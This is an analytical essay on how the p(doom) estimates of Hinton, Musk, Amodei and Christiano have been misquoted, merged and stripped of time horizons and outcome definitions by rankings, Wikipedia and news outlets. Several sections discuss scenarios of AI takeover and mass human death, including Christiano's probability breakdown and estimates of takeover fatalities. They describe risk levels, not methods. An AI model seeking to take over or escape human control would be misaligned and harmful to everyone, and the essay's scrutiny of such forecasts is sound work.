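Hinton gave his next widely reported figure on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026, in the week that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought extinction estimates to a mass audience. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him about a researcher's claim that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade. Hinton said 10 percent seemed "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

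A Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), attributes the claim to Coxon, though Evan Hubinger made it. Its headline, which means roughly that a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity is not scaremongering, includes Hinton's agreement but leaves out his doubt, while the article includes both. The article also reports two remarks that matter more than the 10 percent figure. Hinton said it would be silly to put the risk at only 1 percent, so he thinks some estimates can be ruled out. He also said that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less.

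Hinton's September 2026 answer implies a much more urgent danger than his 2023 figure, but a list that left out the time horizon would make it look like a return to that figure, or even a fall from 10 to 20 percent. Assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance of extinction over 30 years is about 0.35 percent a year, while 10 percent over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year, three times as much. The figure he accepted from Thompson, 20 percent over 20 years, is about 1.1 percent a year, so his 2025 and 2026 answers are almost the same even though one percentage is double the other.

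The real risk probably varies from year to year, since Hinton expects most of the danger to come from systems more intelligent than people. His forecasts of when those systems will arrive have also changed. Fortune reported after the April 2025 interview that he thought AI with humanlike abilities could arrive in ten years or less. His estimate of how soon the danger may come has changed far more clearly than his percentage, and lists are more likely to omit it than any other part of his view.

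Later that September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a New York Times podcast that Hinton's 10 to 20 percent was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the range as applying to "the coming decades", although a month earlier Hinton had talked about ten years or less. Hinton told The Guardian that he had been pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus if they heard it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

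Huang is right that the number has no scientific basis in the usual sense, and Hinton has said much the same. The complaint about Hinton's record is partly fair. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he admitted to Thompson that he had been wrong by about a factor of three. That is a good reason to be cautious about his ten-year estimate. He partly blamed the mistake on underestimating how conservative the medical professions are, which has little bearing on whether the danger from AI is real.

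The bus comparison helps explain why Hinton is relaxed about giving inconsistent figures. A passenger should stay off the bus whether the risk is 10 percent or 20 percent, so either number serves Hinton's purpose. Harford, an economist and newspaper columnist, points out that people make predictions for many reasons, including to get attention, and doubts that trading p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He notes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasts testable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline, a method that is little use for forecasts of human extinction. Hinton's figures work as warnings but are too imprecise to rank him above or below someone who says 12 percent.

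Hinton can also give the warning without a number. The headline and summary of his November 2026 Channel 4 News interview, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), mention a nuclear disaster and "alien beings" that could threaten mankind, but no percentage.

### Which Hinton a reader meets

According to Wikipedia, Hinton privately thinks disaster is more likely than not but defers to his colleagues. Yudkowsky and Soares's page gives only his view that it is more likely than not. The Secure AI Future list puts his estimate at 10 percent, and the Axios round-up of September 2026 puts it at 10 to 20 percent. All four versions come from things he said, but a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the others existed.

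None of the four shows how Hinton's view has changed. Wikipedia's row is the fullest, but it covers a single answer from June 2024 and has no time horizon, so it misses his later remark that the danger could be ten years away or less. The table's format has room for a history, since Dan Hendrycks's row includes a note giving his earlier figure. A similar note for Hinton would have to include the periods ("10 percent within 30 years" in 2023 and "10 percent within ten years" in 2026), or his view would seem unchanged.

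## Elon Musk: a figure borrowed from Hinton

Elon Musk deferred to Hinton, who arrived at his usual 10 to 20 percent partly by deferring to other people. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later started a rival, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Lists usually put him at 10 to 20 percent too, a figure that goes back to a "Great AI Debate" session at the Abundance Summit in March 2024.

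Musk told an audience there was "some chance that it will end humanity", according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. He said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was "about 10% or 20% or something like that", and added that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario".

Hinton's best-known figure at the time was 10 percent within 30 years, without strong regulation. METR's recording, in which he gives 10 to 20 percent, came out three months after Musk spoke. Hinton may have mentioned 20 percent before Musk spoke, or Musk may have been remembering loosely, as his "or something like that" suggests. Musk also left out the 30-year horizon and the condition about regulation.

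### Counting one opinion twice

Hinton and Musk have separate rows in the lists, so they appear to have studied the question independently and reached similar answers. In September 2026 Axios named them one after the other as influential figures who had echoed Evan Hubinger's view for years, but didn't mention that Musk had credited his number to Hinton.

Counting Hinton and Musk separately can noticeably change a list's average. Suppose a list has three rows: Hinton at 15 percent (the middle of his range), Musk at 15 percent and a sceptic at zero. The average is 10 percent, but it falls to 7.5 percent if Hinton and Musk count as one opinion.

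Two estimates are usually more informative than one independent estimate but less informative than two. If they are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is as informative as 2/(1 + r) independent estimates. This equals 2 when r = 0, about 1.1 when r = 0.8, and 1 when r = 1, so at r = 0.8 the second row adds very little. Nobody can measure r for Hinton and Musk, but it is presumably high because Musk cites Hinton for his number.

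Musk seems to have taken his number from Hinton, but his row still has some value because he was worried about AI long before Hinton spoke out. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), the interviewer reminded him of a podcast from about ten years earlier in which he had said that rapid self-improvement by AI was what terrified him most, and that people would be its pet Labradors at best. He also probably wouldn't have agreed with Hinton if 10 or 20 percent had struck him as absurd.

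Musk may also have influenced Hinton. Benzinga reported in June 2024 that Musk had called Hinton one of the smartest people, and that Hinton agreed with Musk about the threat from AI, though not about much else. If Musk's opinion was among those Hinton took into account in the METR recording that month, Hinton was partly deferring to a figure Musk had borrowed from him.

VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024) reported that Musk saw a chance of AI ending humanity and that Hinton "agreed with the billionaire", although Musk had taken the figure from Hinton. Readers would have thought that a leading scientist had checked and confirmed Musk's estimate.

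### Whether the risk is worth taking

When Musk said that the positive scenario "outweighs" the negative one, he may have meant only that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. His comment on a clip of the talk, posted on X on 28 March, supports this reading. He said that outcomes ranged "from terrible to great" and that he thought great was more likely (Benzinga, 2024). Business Insider, in its headline, took him to mean that "we should do it anyway", which is a judgement about whether the risk is worth taking.

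The second claim needs a further argument, since a 20 percent chance of something terrible can outweigh an 80 percent chance of something good. Let G be the gain from a good outcome and L the loss from extinction, both compared with never building the technology. At a 20 percent risk, the gamble pays on average if

0.8 × G > 0.2 × L

so G has to be more than a quarter of L. At 10 percent it has to be more than a ninth. Somebody who cares mainly about people alive today, and expects AI to make them enormously rich and healthy, might accept that. Somebody who also counts all the generations that would never be born would probably put L far too high. The sum also leaves out the option of building the technology later, when it might be safer.

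Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who puts the probability of doom at 99.999999 percent, found Musk's estimate "a bit too conservative". He told Business Insider he wasn't sure why Musk thought pursuing the technology was a good idea. He said building it before competitors would not help, because uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad whoever builds it.

The Wikipedia and PauseAI tables leave out this debate. They give Musk's percentage and the companies he runs, but not his view that the good outcome outweighs the bad. Below its ranking, PauseAI tells readers that, however high their p(doom), they probably agree that AI companies should not be allowed to gamble with everyone's future. A table of probabilities doesn't have to record what each person wants to do about the risk, but readers of a campaign page will naturally take a high figure as support for the campaign. Since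 Musk owns one of the companies PauseAI is criticizing, a short note in his row would correct that impression.

### What Musk has said since

| Date and occasion | Musk's answer | Outcome and period |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, Abundance Summit | "about 10% or 20% or something like that" | AI ends humanity, no period |
| October 2024, investment conference in Riyadh | "could be 10% to 20%" | AI "goes bad", no period |
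| March 2025, Ted Cruz's podcast | "maybe 10%", or 10 to 20% (transcripts differ) | killer robots annihilate humanity, within about ten years |
| December 2025, Katie Miller's podcast | would slow AI down if he could | no percentage |
| July 2026, The Economist | "It's not zero" | risk from AI and robots, no period |
| September 2026, China Media Group | about 10% | a bad outcome, no period |
| October 2026, Walter Isaacson's podcast | the risk remains | a threat to human survival, no percentage |
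| December 2026, Tablet | not zero | superintelligence destroys all or nearly all of humanity |

In the Riyadh remarks quoted in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad"* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), Musk gave the range without crediting Hinton. He also described the outcome more vaguely than before, since AI could go bad without killing everybody. He was reportedly in talks at the time to raise money for xAI at a valuation of about $40 billion.

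On his podcast, Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". In The Singju Post's transcript (2025), Musk replies, "Likely, maybe 10%," and gives a time frame of ten years. The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us* quotes him as saying "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", with a time frame of five to ten years. The Spectator's version is probably closer to what he said, because "Likely, maybe 10%" makes little sense unless a number is missing before "likely". Musk then described the glass as "80 to 90% full", which also fits a risk of 10 to 20 percent.

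Musk's ten-year horizon makes his answer considerably more alarming than Hinton's 2023 figure. If the risk is constant, 10 to 20 percent over ten years is between 1 and 2.2 percent a year, roughly three to six times Hinton's rate. None of the lists include Musk's ten-year horizon.

Musk's attitude has changed more than his probability estimate. In July 2025 he said AI would "most likely" be good and that he wanted to be around to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). That December he told Katie Miller that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, and that he had had nightmares about AI many days in a row (transcript in The Singju Post). By July 2026 he was saying that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it".

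### A number the interviewer supplied

The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, interviewed Musk after SpaceX had gone public. His AI company was by then part of SpaceX and was called SpaceXAI. Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had told Cruz there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of killer robots wiping out humanity, and asked whether he had changed his mind. He said the risk still wasn't zero, but that he had decided to look on the bright side because he saw no way to stop AI. When she asked again whether he still thought the chance was 10 to 20 percent, he replied that "in the long run, we're all dead" and talked about the end of the universe.

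Musk neither repeated nor withdrew the figure. The summary in CEOInterviews.AI's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) says he "maintained" a 10 to 20 percent chance, but in the transcript on the same page only Minton Beddoes mentions those numbers. Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* also presents the range as a "stark assessment" that Musk himself gave in the interview. Hinton, by contrast, had answered "more or less" when Nicholas Thompson offered him a figure.

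Minton Beddoes also asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up. "Yes," he said, but suppose "you can't do anything about it". This is his answer to Hinton's comparison with a bus that nobody would board, which assumes that the passengers can stay off. Musk thinks they are already on board. If he is right, the only useful question is how to make AI safer, and he did suggest that competitors should get a week or two to test each other's models before release. But he runs one of the companies developing AI, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* points out that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests".

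Earlier in the interview, Musk was asked whether people would still be in control in ten years. He said he thought it unlikely, since the gap in intelligence between AI and people would be far larger than the gap between people and chimpanzees. He hopes that AI with good values will look after humanity, and he mostly expects to like the result. But if "doom" includes an AI takeover that everyone survives, his probability must be above 50 percent, several times the figure in the lists.

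Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent became news again in September 2026. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reported on 9 September that Cruz had "revealed" Musk's prediction. Two days later, *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire l'humanité* (Guénet, 2026) used the present tense, presenting the figure as Musk's current view. Cruz may have been describing a private conversation, but he could just as well have been remembering an episode of his own public podcast from eighteen months before.

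Later that month Musk told China Media Group, a Chinese state broadcaster, that the chance of a good outcome was about 90 percent and the chance of a bad one about 10 percent, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). This is a Russian report of an interview for a Chinese audience, so it is weak evidence for his exact words. But it fits with what he told Cruz, and it counts against the idea that he stopped giving percentages once SpaceX had shareholders to reassure.

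He gave no percentage in his other answers that autumn. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles he joked that everyone was going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026). In October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that the threat to human survival remained, but that nobody could stop the race alone and it was better to take part than to watch (虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) has a Chinese translation). On 1 December he told Tablet magazine that the chance of a superintelligence destroying all or nearly all of humanity was not zero, 观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) reported.

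### Musk's row on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's *P(doom)* page listed Musk's figure as "10–20%" in a copy from 18 May 2025 and as "c. 10–30%" by 16 June. Copies from March 2026 still had the wider range, but by late 2026 the page again listed "c. 10–20%".

Musk did not say 30 percent in any of the statements above. The August 2025 copy cites the Business Insider story about the Abundance Summit, but that story's headline gives 20 percent as the upper figure. Musk had just told Cruz "maybe 10%", but a reader who compared the May and June versions would have thought he had become more worried that spring.

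It is unclear why editors made either change, but the 30 could be a slip made during a large revision. Many references in the August copy have a retrieval date of 31 May 2025, so somebody was probably working through the table that day. Between May and August, editors also put "c." in front of several other figures and changed Yoshua Bengio's from 20 to 50 percent without adding a new source. The 30 could also have come from another list. An older draft of PauseAI's ranking, which runs from the lowest figure to the highest, has Musk above Khan and Bengio, so PauseAI must once have given him at least 15 percent and probably more.

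The correction to 10 to 20 percent made the row match its source again. The row still has no date, although the table has a date column and Musk gave the talk in March 2024. Even after the correction, a newsletter table that followed Hubinger's post in September 2026 put Musk at 10 to 30 percent.

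## Dario Amodei: from 10 to 25 percent to "really, really badly"

Wikipedia's row for Dario Amodei dates his estimate of "10-25%" to 17 September 2025, but that range comes from a podcast released almost two years earlier. He said 25 percent on that September day.

Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He was vice president of research at OpenAI before he cofounded Anthropic. He has given or accepted several percentages since 2023, each for a differently worded outcome and none with a time period.

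| Date and occasion | How the number came up | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Fortune | asked if he was an optimist or a pessimist | "maybe 10% or 20%" | AI "will go wrong" |
| October 2023, The Logan Bartlett Show | in a discussion of catastrophe | 10–25% | something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" |
| 17 September 2025, Axios summit | asked for his p(doom) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |
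| June 2026, Bloomberg's The Circuit | the interviewer quoted his range to him | did not dispute 10–25% | "civilizational collapse" |

### The podcast behind the range

In a 6 October 2023 episode of The Logan Bartlett Show, a technology podcast hosted by a software investor, Amodei put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, according to NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023).

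It is unclear how Bartlett put the question. Amodei's answer presumably comes from an almost three-minute chapter called "Probability of AI Catastrophe" in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023). A separate 35-second chapter, "Will AI destroy humanity?", comes nearly forty minutes earlier, so whoever wrote the chapter list apparently saw catastrophe and the destruction of humanity as different topics. The "2030" in the episode's title refers to Amodei's predictions in general, though a careless compiler could take it for the time horizon of his probability estimate. The sister podcast Unsupervised Learning re-released the interview as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on the Future of AGI* and added "AI Doom Chances" to the title.

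Amodei's range covered the risk of something going wrong with the AI itself, which IBTimes UK also reported, as well as conflict and misuse by people. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon would therefore count.

Adding causes together makes a large difference. Suppose that somebody gives each of the three a 7 percent chance of producing a catastrophe, and treats them as independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

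1 − 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 = 19.6%

This person could answer "about 20 percent" on Bartlett's show and "7 percent" to an interviewer who asked only about AI escaping human control. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent seems to be mainly about an AI takeover, so he may well be more worried about a takeover than Amodei is, even though Amodei's range goes higher.

Three months before the podcast, Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his guess was things would go really well, but that there was a "maybe 10% or 20%" risk they would go wrong. "Go wrong" is milder than his description on the podcast, so it should be at least as likely, yet the top of his range was five points lower. He may have become more worried over the summer, but it is more likely that he was speaking loosely both times and the difference means nothing.

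### How "catastrophically wrong" became "destroying humanity"

Within weeks, several outlets made the statement more frightening. IBTimes UK quoted his phrase about human civilisation, but opened by saying that the chance of AI "destroying the world" could be "as high as 25 per ...". NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the media, printed the full range under a headline that gave AI a "One-in-Four Chance of Destroying Humans". The Blaze's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* also had "one in four" and "destroying humanity" in its headline. The article cited the Daily Mail and gave the range as 10 to 25 percent, but applied it to the destruction of humanity.

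These headlines dropped the bottom of the range and replaced a catastrophe with extinction. Either change alone would have been misleading.

The source of the range was later misreported as well. Crouse (2025), in *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*, attributed it to an interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. The figure had appeared in print twenty months before Crouse's article. Shapira often discusses such estimates, so Crouse may have found the figure in something Shapira published and assumed he was the original interviewer.

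### "I really hate that term"

Amodei gave his best-known figure at the Axios AI+ DC Summit in Washington on 17 September 2025. Jim VandeHei, Axios' chief executive, asked for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

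The article defines p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei had just objected to the term, and he instead gave a probability that things go "really, really badly". That could mean extinction, but it could equally mean a permanent dictatorship that runs on AI or a long economic collapse. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted it as a "society-ending disaster", which is a reasonable guess but more specific than the quotation.

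His two percentages add up to 100, so they exclude a future that is merely disappointing, though such a future is clearly possible. He was probably dividing the possibilities roughly into good and bad, as people do on stage, and the 25 percent may include outcomes that he wouldn't have called catastrophic in 2023.

Neither of his descriptions clearly refers to extinction, but his figures appear beside others that do. In September 2026 Axios quoted "really, really badly" correctly, but in an article with "extinction" in its headline and just after Hinton's estimate for human extinction. A reader would naturally assume that Amodei's 25 percent was also for extinction. If a third of the bad outcomes he has in mind would kill everybody, his probability of extinction is about 8 percent. His employee Evan Hubinger gave a higher figure, over 10 percent, for the next ten years alone, yet a list ranked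 by their stated figures would put Amodei well above him.

### Whether 25 percent was a rise

Amodei may have become more worried. The new figure, 25 percent, is above the middle of his old range, 17.5 percent. He had two more years of evidence by then, and he could have repeated the range but chose its highest value.

But the old range already included 25 percent, and Axios noted in its report on the summit that he was on the record with that number. He may simply have given the top of his range, perhaps because a single number is easier to say on stage.

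The change in which outcome he was estimating could also explain the whole difference. Suppose that in both years he thought there was a 17 percent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, an 8 percent chance of something bad but less severe, such as lasting mass unemployment, and a 75 percent chance that all would go well. Without changing his mind, he would have given a range around 17 percent when asked about catastrophe and 25 percent when asked to divide the future into very good and very bad.

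He most likely gave the top of his old range for a vaguer outcome. In an interview the following June, he did not dispute the full range and said he was "increasingly optimistic" about getting through the dangers, which is also evidence against a rise in his estimate.

### Two answers in one row

Wikipedia's row combines Amodei's range from 2023 with the date from 2025. Its only reference is Axios' report of the summit, which includes the 25 percent figure but not the 10 percent. An editor accessed that report on 19 September 2025, two days after the summit. Perhaps somebody updated the date and reference of an older entry without changing the range.

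The result makes the lower figure look two years more recent than it is and hides the change from a range to a single number, which is the only evidence that his estimate rose. Hinton's row has two labelled figures, and Amodei's could too: "10–25% (civilisation-scale catastrophe, October 2023); 25% ('really, really badly', September 2025)".

The merged row may still describe Amodei's view accurately, since he accepted the same range in an interview nine months after the date in the table. But the row would then need the date of that interview and a source that contains both numbers.

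### The range in 2026

In early 2026, Amodei wrote in a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that humanity was entering a "rite of passage" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its institutions were mature enough for the power AI would give them. Axios, which saw the essay before publication, described it as a warning of "real danger" of damage to civilisation.

The essay's opening uses words of this kind and gives no probability of catastrophe. It first advises against "doomerism", which includes the belief that doom is inevitable. Amodei calls that belief false and self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are far more pessimistic, have a similar worry about p(doom) figures.

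The percentage came up again in June, when Emily Chang interviewed Amodei for Bloomberg's The Circuit. She told him he had said there was "roughly a 10% to 25% chance of civilizational collapse", and asked if something Anthropic built could be the cause. "I certainly hope not," he said, according to Cockatoo's machine transcript. He attributed "that probability" to the technology itself and to the many countries and companies that could build it, with new ones appearing if any dropped out.

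The site summary of the longer version, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), says that he "reaffirmed" the range. That is a little strong, since Chang supplied the number. But Amodei did explain where the risk came from, which Musk didn't do when The Economist read his old estimate back to him. Amodei also didn't correct Chang's word "collapse", which is narrower than Amodei's original wording because a dictatorship that lasted for centuries could be a catastrophe without anything collapsing.

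Amodei then compared Anthropic to an airline that might be ten times safer than its competitors and still be unable to promise that its planes would never crash. Chang made the familiar reply that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. That is a reason not to build the technology at all, but Amodei was arguing that others will build it anyway and that a safer company improves the odds. According to the summary, he also said that Anthropic lowers the probability of catastrophe more than it raises it.

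His range can't settle that argument, because it describes only a world in which Anthropic exists. To show that the company makes people safer, he would also need to estimate the risk without it, accounting for how far Anthropic has sped up its competitors. Suppose the risk is 20 percent with Anthropic. The company has done a great deal of good if the risk would have been 25 percent without it, and a great deal of harm if it would have been 15 percent, but Amodei's p(doom) could be 20 percent in either case.

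Amodei's old 25 percent figure circulated again after Hubinger's post that September, but Amodei himself told CBS that the "exponential" growth of AI was a "warning sign that we need to slow down". The headlines and summaries of the two CBS News reports, *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks* (2026) and *"exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"* (2026), contain no percentage.

It would be surprising if his estimate really had stayed the same from October 2023 to June 2026. AI improved enormously in that time, and Anthropic grew from a start-up into a company that Chang said was worth nearly a trillion dollars. He probably uses the range to mean that disaster is unlikely but far too likely to ignore, in which case he would have little reason to change it. Another possibility is that good and bad news cancelled out.

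### Candour or marketing

People disagree about why the head of an AI company would give such a number. Amodei says he believes it. He complained to Axios in 2025 that everyone assumes both the optimists and the doomers are exaggerating, and nobody asks, "Well, what if they're right?" Axios' reporters took the question seriously, noting that at least ten people had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Others think the warnings are good for business. Tangermann, in *the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*, argues that AI leaders gain by frightening investors, because a technology that could devastate humanity must be very powerful. Crouse mentions the same view under the name "grim marketing". Some critics in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also see a political motive, and accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of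 inviting regulation that would protect them from competitors. Nvidia has made a similar charge against Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

In August 2026 Amodei denied on X that he was responsible for the public's sense of doom, though he acknowledged problems of trust, Fortune (2026) reported. He had already told Chang that his remarks about job losses "always get cut out of context to three seconds", leaving only "doom is coming". Anthropic was withholding a model, Mythos, from general release at the time. When Chang asked about critics who called the warnings over it "just good marketing", Amodei said that holding it back had hurt the company enormously.

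The marketing theory explains some warnings better than others. A company that says its model is dangerously good at finding security flaws is also advertising the model. Telling people that the whole industry has up to a one in four chance of ending in catastrophe is less obviously good for Anthropic's sales, especially when the interviewer has to ask for the number. The political motive is more plausible, since a frightened public may well demand rules that only large companies can afford. But Amodei could want such rules because he is frightened too, and an honest warning can still be profitable. His motives matter most to readers who have only his word for the risk, since he has never published a calculation behind the percentage that they could check.

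## Paul Christiano and Yoshua Bengio: estimates with stated parts

Unlike Amodei, Paul Christiano and Yoshua Bengio have each shown at least part of the calculation behind their estimates, but people compiling lists still had trouble deciding which number to use.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he worked from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people prefer. He was running a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, when he appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless in an episode dated 22 April 2023, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023). Five days later he published a post, "My views on 'doom'", largely because people had misinterpreted some numbers he quoted on a podcast.

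### The numbers in Christiano's post

| Outcome | Probability | How Christiano divided it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that people build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

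"Powerful" AI here means AI that makes human labour obsolete. The ten years begin when somebody builds it, not in 2023.

The three probabilities add up to 88 percent, but the sum is meaningless because the outcomes overlap. If AI took over and killed most people within a few years, all three would have happened. To get numbers that can be added, one has to split the future into outcomes that exclude each other:

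| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 22% − 11% = 11% |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The bad outcomes add up to 46 percent. Counting any takeover or mass death as doom, but not a dystopia run by people, gives 31 percent, a figure Christiano never stated.

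One reader noticed that the ten-year limit applied to the deaths but not to the takeover, so a takeover that killed most people in the twelfth year would count toward the 22 percent but not the 11 percent. Christiano replied that he thought almost all the takeover risk fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two. Other readers drew diagrams to see how the numbers fit together, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* collects some of them.

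Christiano asked people to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only the 15 percent estimate for AI that people build had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

In the comments, Christiano also estimated that his 15 percent would rise to about 50 if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, though he warned that "no effort" was hard to define. He therefore expected precautions to prevent most of the takeovers that would otherwise happen. Giving both numbers largely answers Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to a single p(doom).

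A commenter had put the risk above 95 percent if governance was absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano thought the gap between 50 and 95 percent reflected a real disagreement. The commenter believed that building powerful AI was easier than aligning it, while Christiano had not been persuaded that takeover was the default and thought companies might solve the problem simply because they wanted a good product. But part of the gap came from the condition, because the commenter was assuming that whatever people tried had proved insufficient, which is close to assuming the takeover.

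### Two headlines from one interview

The podcast hosts had asked Christiano about the chances of "the AI alignment doom scenario". He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and up to a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Bove (2023) quotes both figures in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*. Both are consistent with the post, where the probability of takeover with most people dead is 11 percent and that of the ruined future is 46 percent.

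Bove's headline used the lower figure, as did the podcast's newsletter. There Hoffman, in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, called the odds "low(ish)" but alarming given what was at stake. On 3 May, the same day Fortune published its article, the Independent used the higher figure in its headline. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, left out the 10 to 20 percent estimate, although Christiano's post had been online for six days.

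Cuthbertson wrote that Christiano saw a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity". But about a third of the 46 percent was for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy. Christiano had explained on the podcast that he expected change to speed up so much after human-level AI that many troubles would "feel like AI problems" because they followed so soon. Cuthbertson quoted this too, but readers could not tell that it helped explain the 50 percent estimate.

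People who followed the subject knew Christiano for the lower number. The blogger Scott Alexander had listed him at 10 to 20 percent in an essay that the SSC Podcast (2023) released as audio a month before the Bankless episode. AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a database of such estimates, lists a still lower figure of 10 percent from 2019. That figure is the expected loss in the future's value from failing to align AI, not the probability of an event. It could result from a 10 percent chance of losing all that value or a 20 percent chance of losing half.

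A ranking could therefore list Christiano at about 20 percent, level with Bengio, or at about 50 percent, level with Geoffrey Irving. A list of estimates of the chance that most humans will die should use 20. Existential catastrophe usually includes any permanent ruin of humanity's future, so a list about it can reasonably use 46 or "about 50". The 50 should not appear beside other people's estimates of extinction.

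### How the lists changed him

An early draft of PauseAI's list places Christiano between Lina Khan and Elon Musk, with a note that "cumulative risks" rise to 50 percent at human-level AI. In a later draft, online by November 2024, PauseAI removed the note and moved him up next to Holden Karnofsky, whom Alexander's list had at 50 percent. The two positions match the two figures Christiano gave in the same interview, so the move isn't evidence that he had become more worried.

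The later draft also gave him a new title, "Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute". The institute, a US government body, was created in November 2023, and Christiano joined it in 2024. He had given his estimate of around 50 percent earlier, as the head of a small nonprofit. PauseAI kept the new title in later versions of the ranking, with no date for the estimate, so a reader would naturally think that he had made it while he was the government's head of AI safety.

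Yudkowsky and Soares's quotation page, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, makes the same mistake more explicitly by printing "2023" beside the government title. It otherwise presents Christiano's estimates better than any of the rankings, quoting both the 20 percent and the 46 percent in his own words, including the ten-year periods. The Independent's label "ChatGPT creator" was also misleading. Christiano's work on training methods contributed to ChatGPT, but he had left OpenAI before the company released it.

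In August 2025 Wikipedia listed Christiano at 50 percent, citing only the Independent article and giving no explanation. By late 2026 editors had added a footnote linking to his post, probably in October, since they retrieved the post on the 7th of that month. According to the footnote, the probability is about 50 percent for an irreversibly messed-up future and about 20 percent each for human extinction and AI takeover, and these partly overlap. The row still gives the date of the newspaper article, not of the podcast or the post.

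The footnote is a great improvement, but it changes "most humans die" to human extinction. Christiano said he meant more than half of humanity, so his prediction could be right even if three billion people survived. He is partly responsible for the confusion, because his post calls the 9 percent for deaths without a takeover an "additional extinction probability". He later admitted that he had been imprecise in treating extinction and the death of most humans as nearly the same.

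The difference could be large. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with only about a 25 percent chance of killing everyone, since even badly aligned AI might care a little about keeping humans alive. Combined with Christiano's 22 percent chance of takeover, that gives a 5.5 percent chance of extinction. Even if all of his 9 percent for deaths without a takeover counted as extinction, the total would be 14.5 percent, well below the footnote's 20 percent.

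### New numbers in September 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he also became a member of its Safety and Security Committee and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

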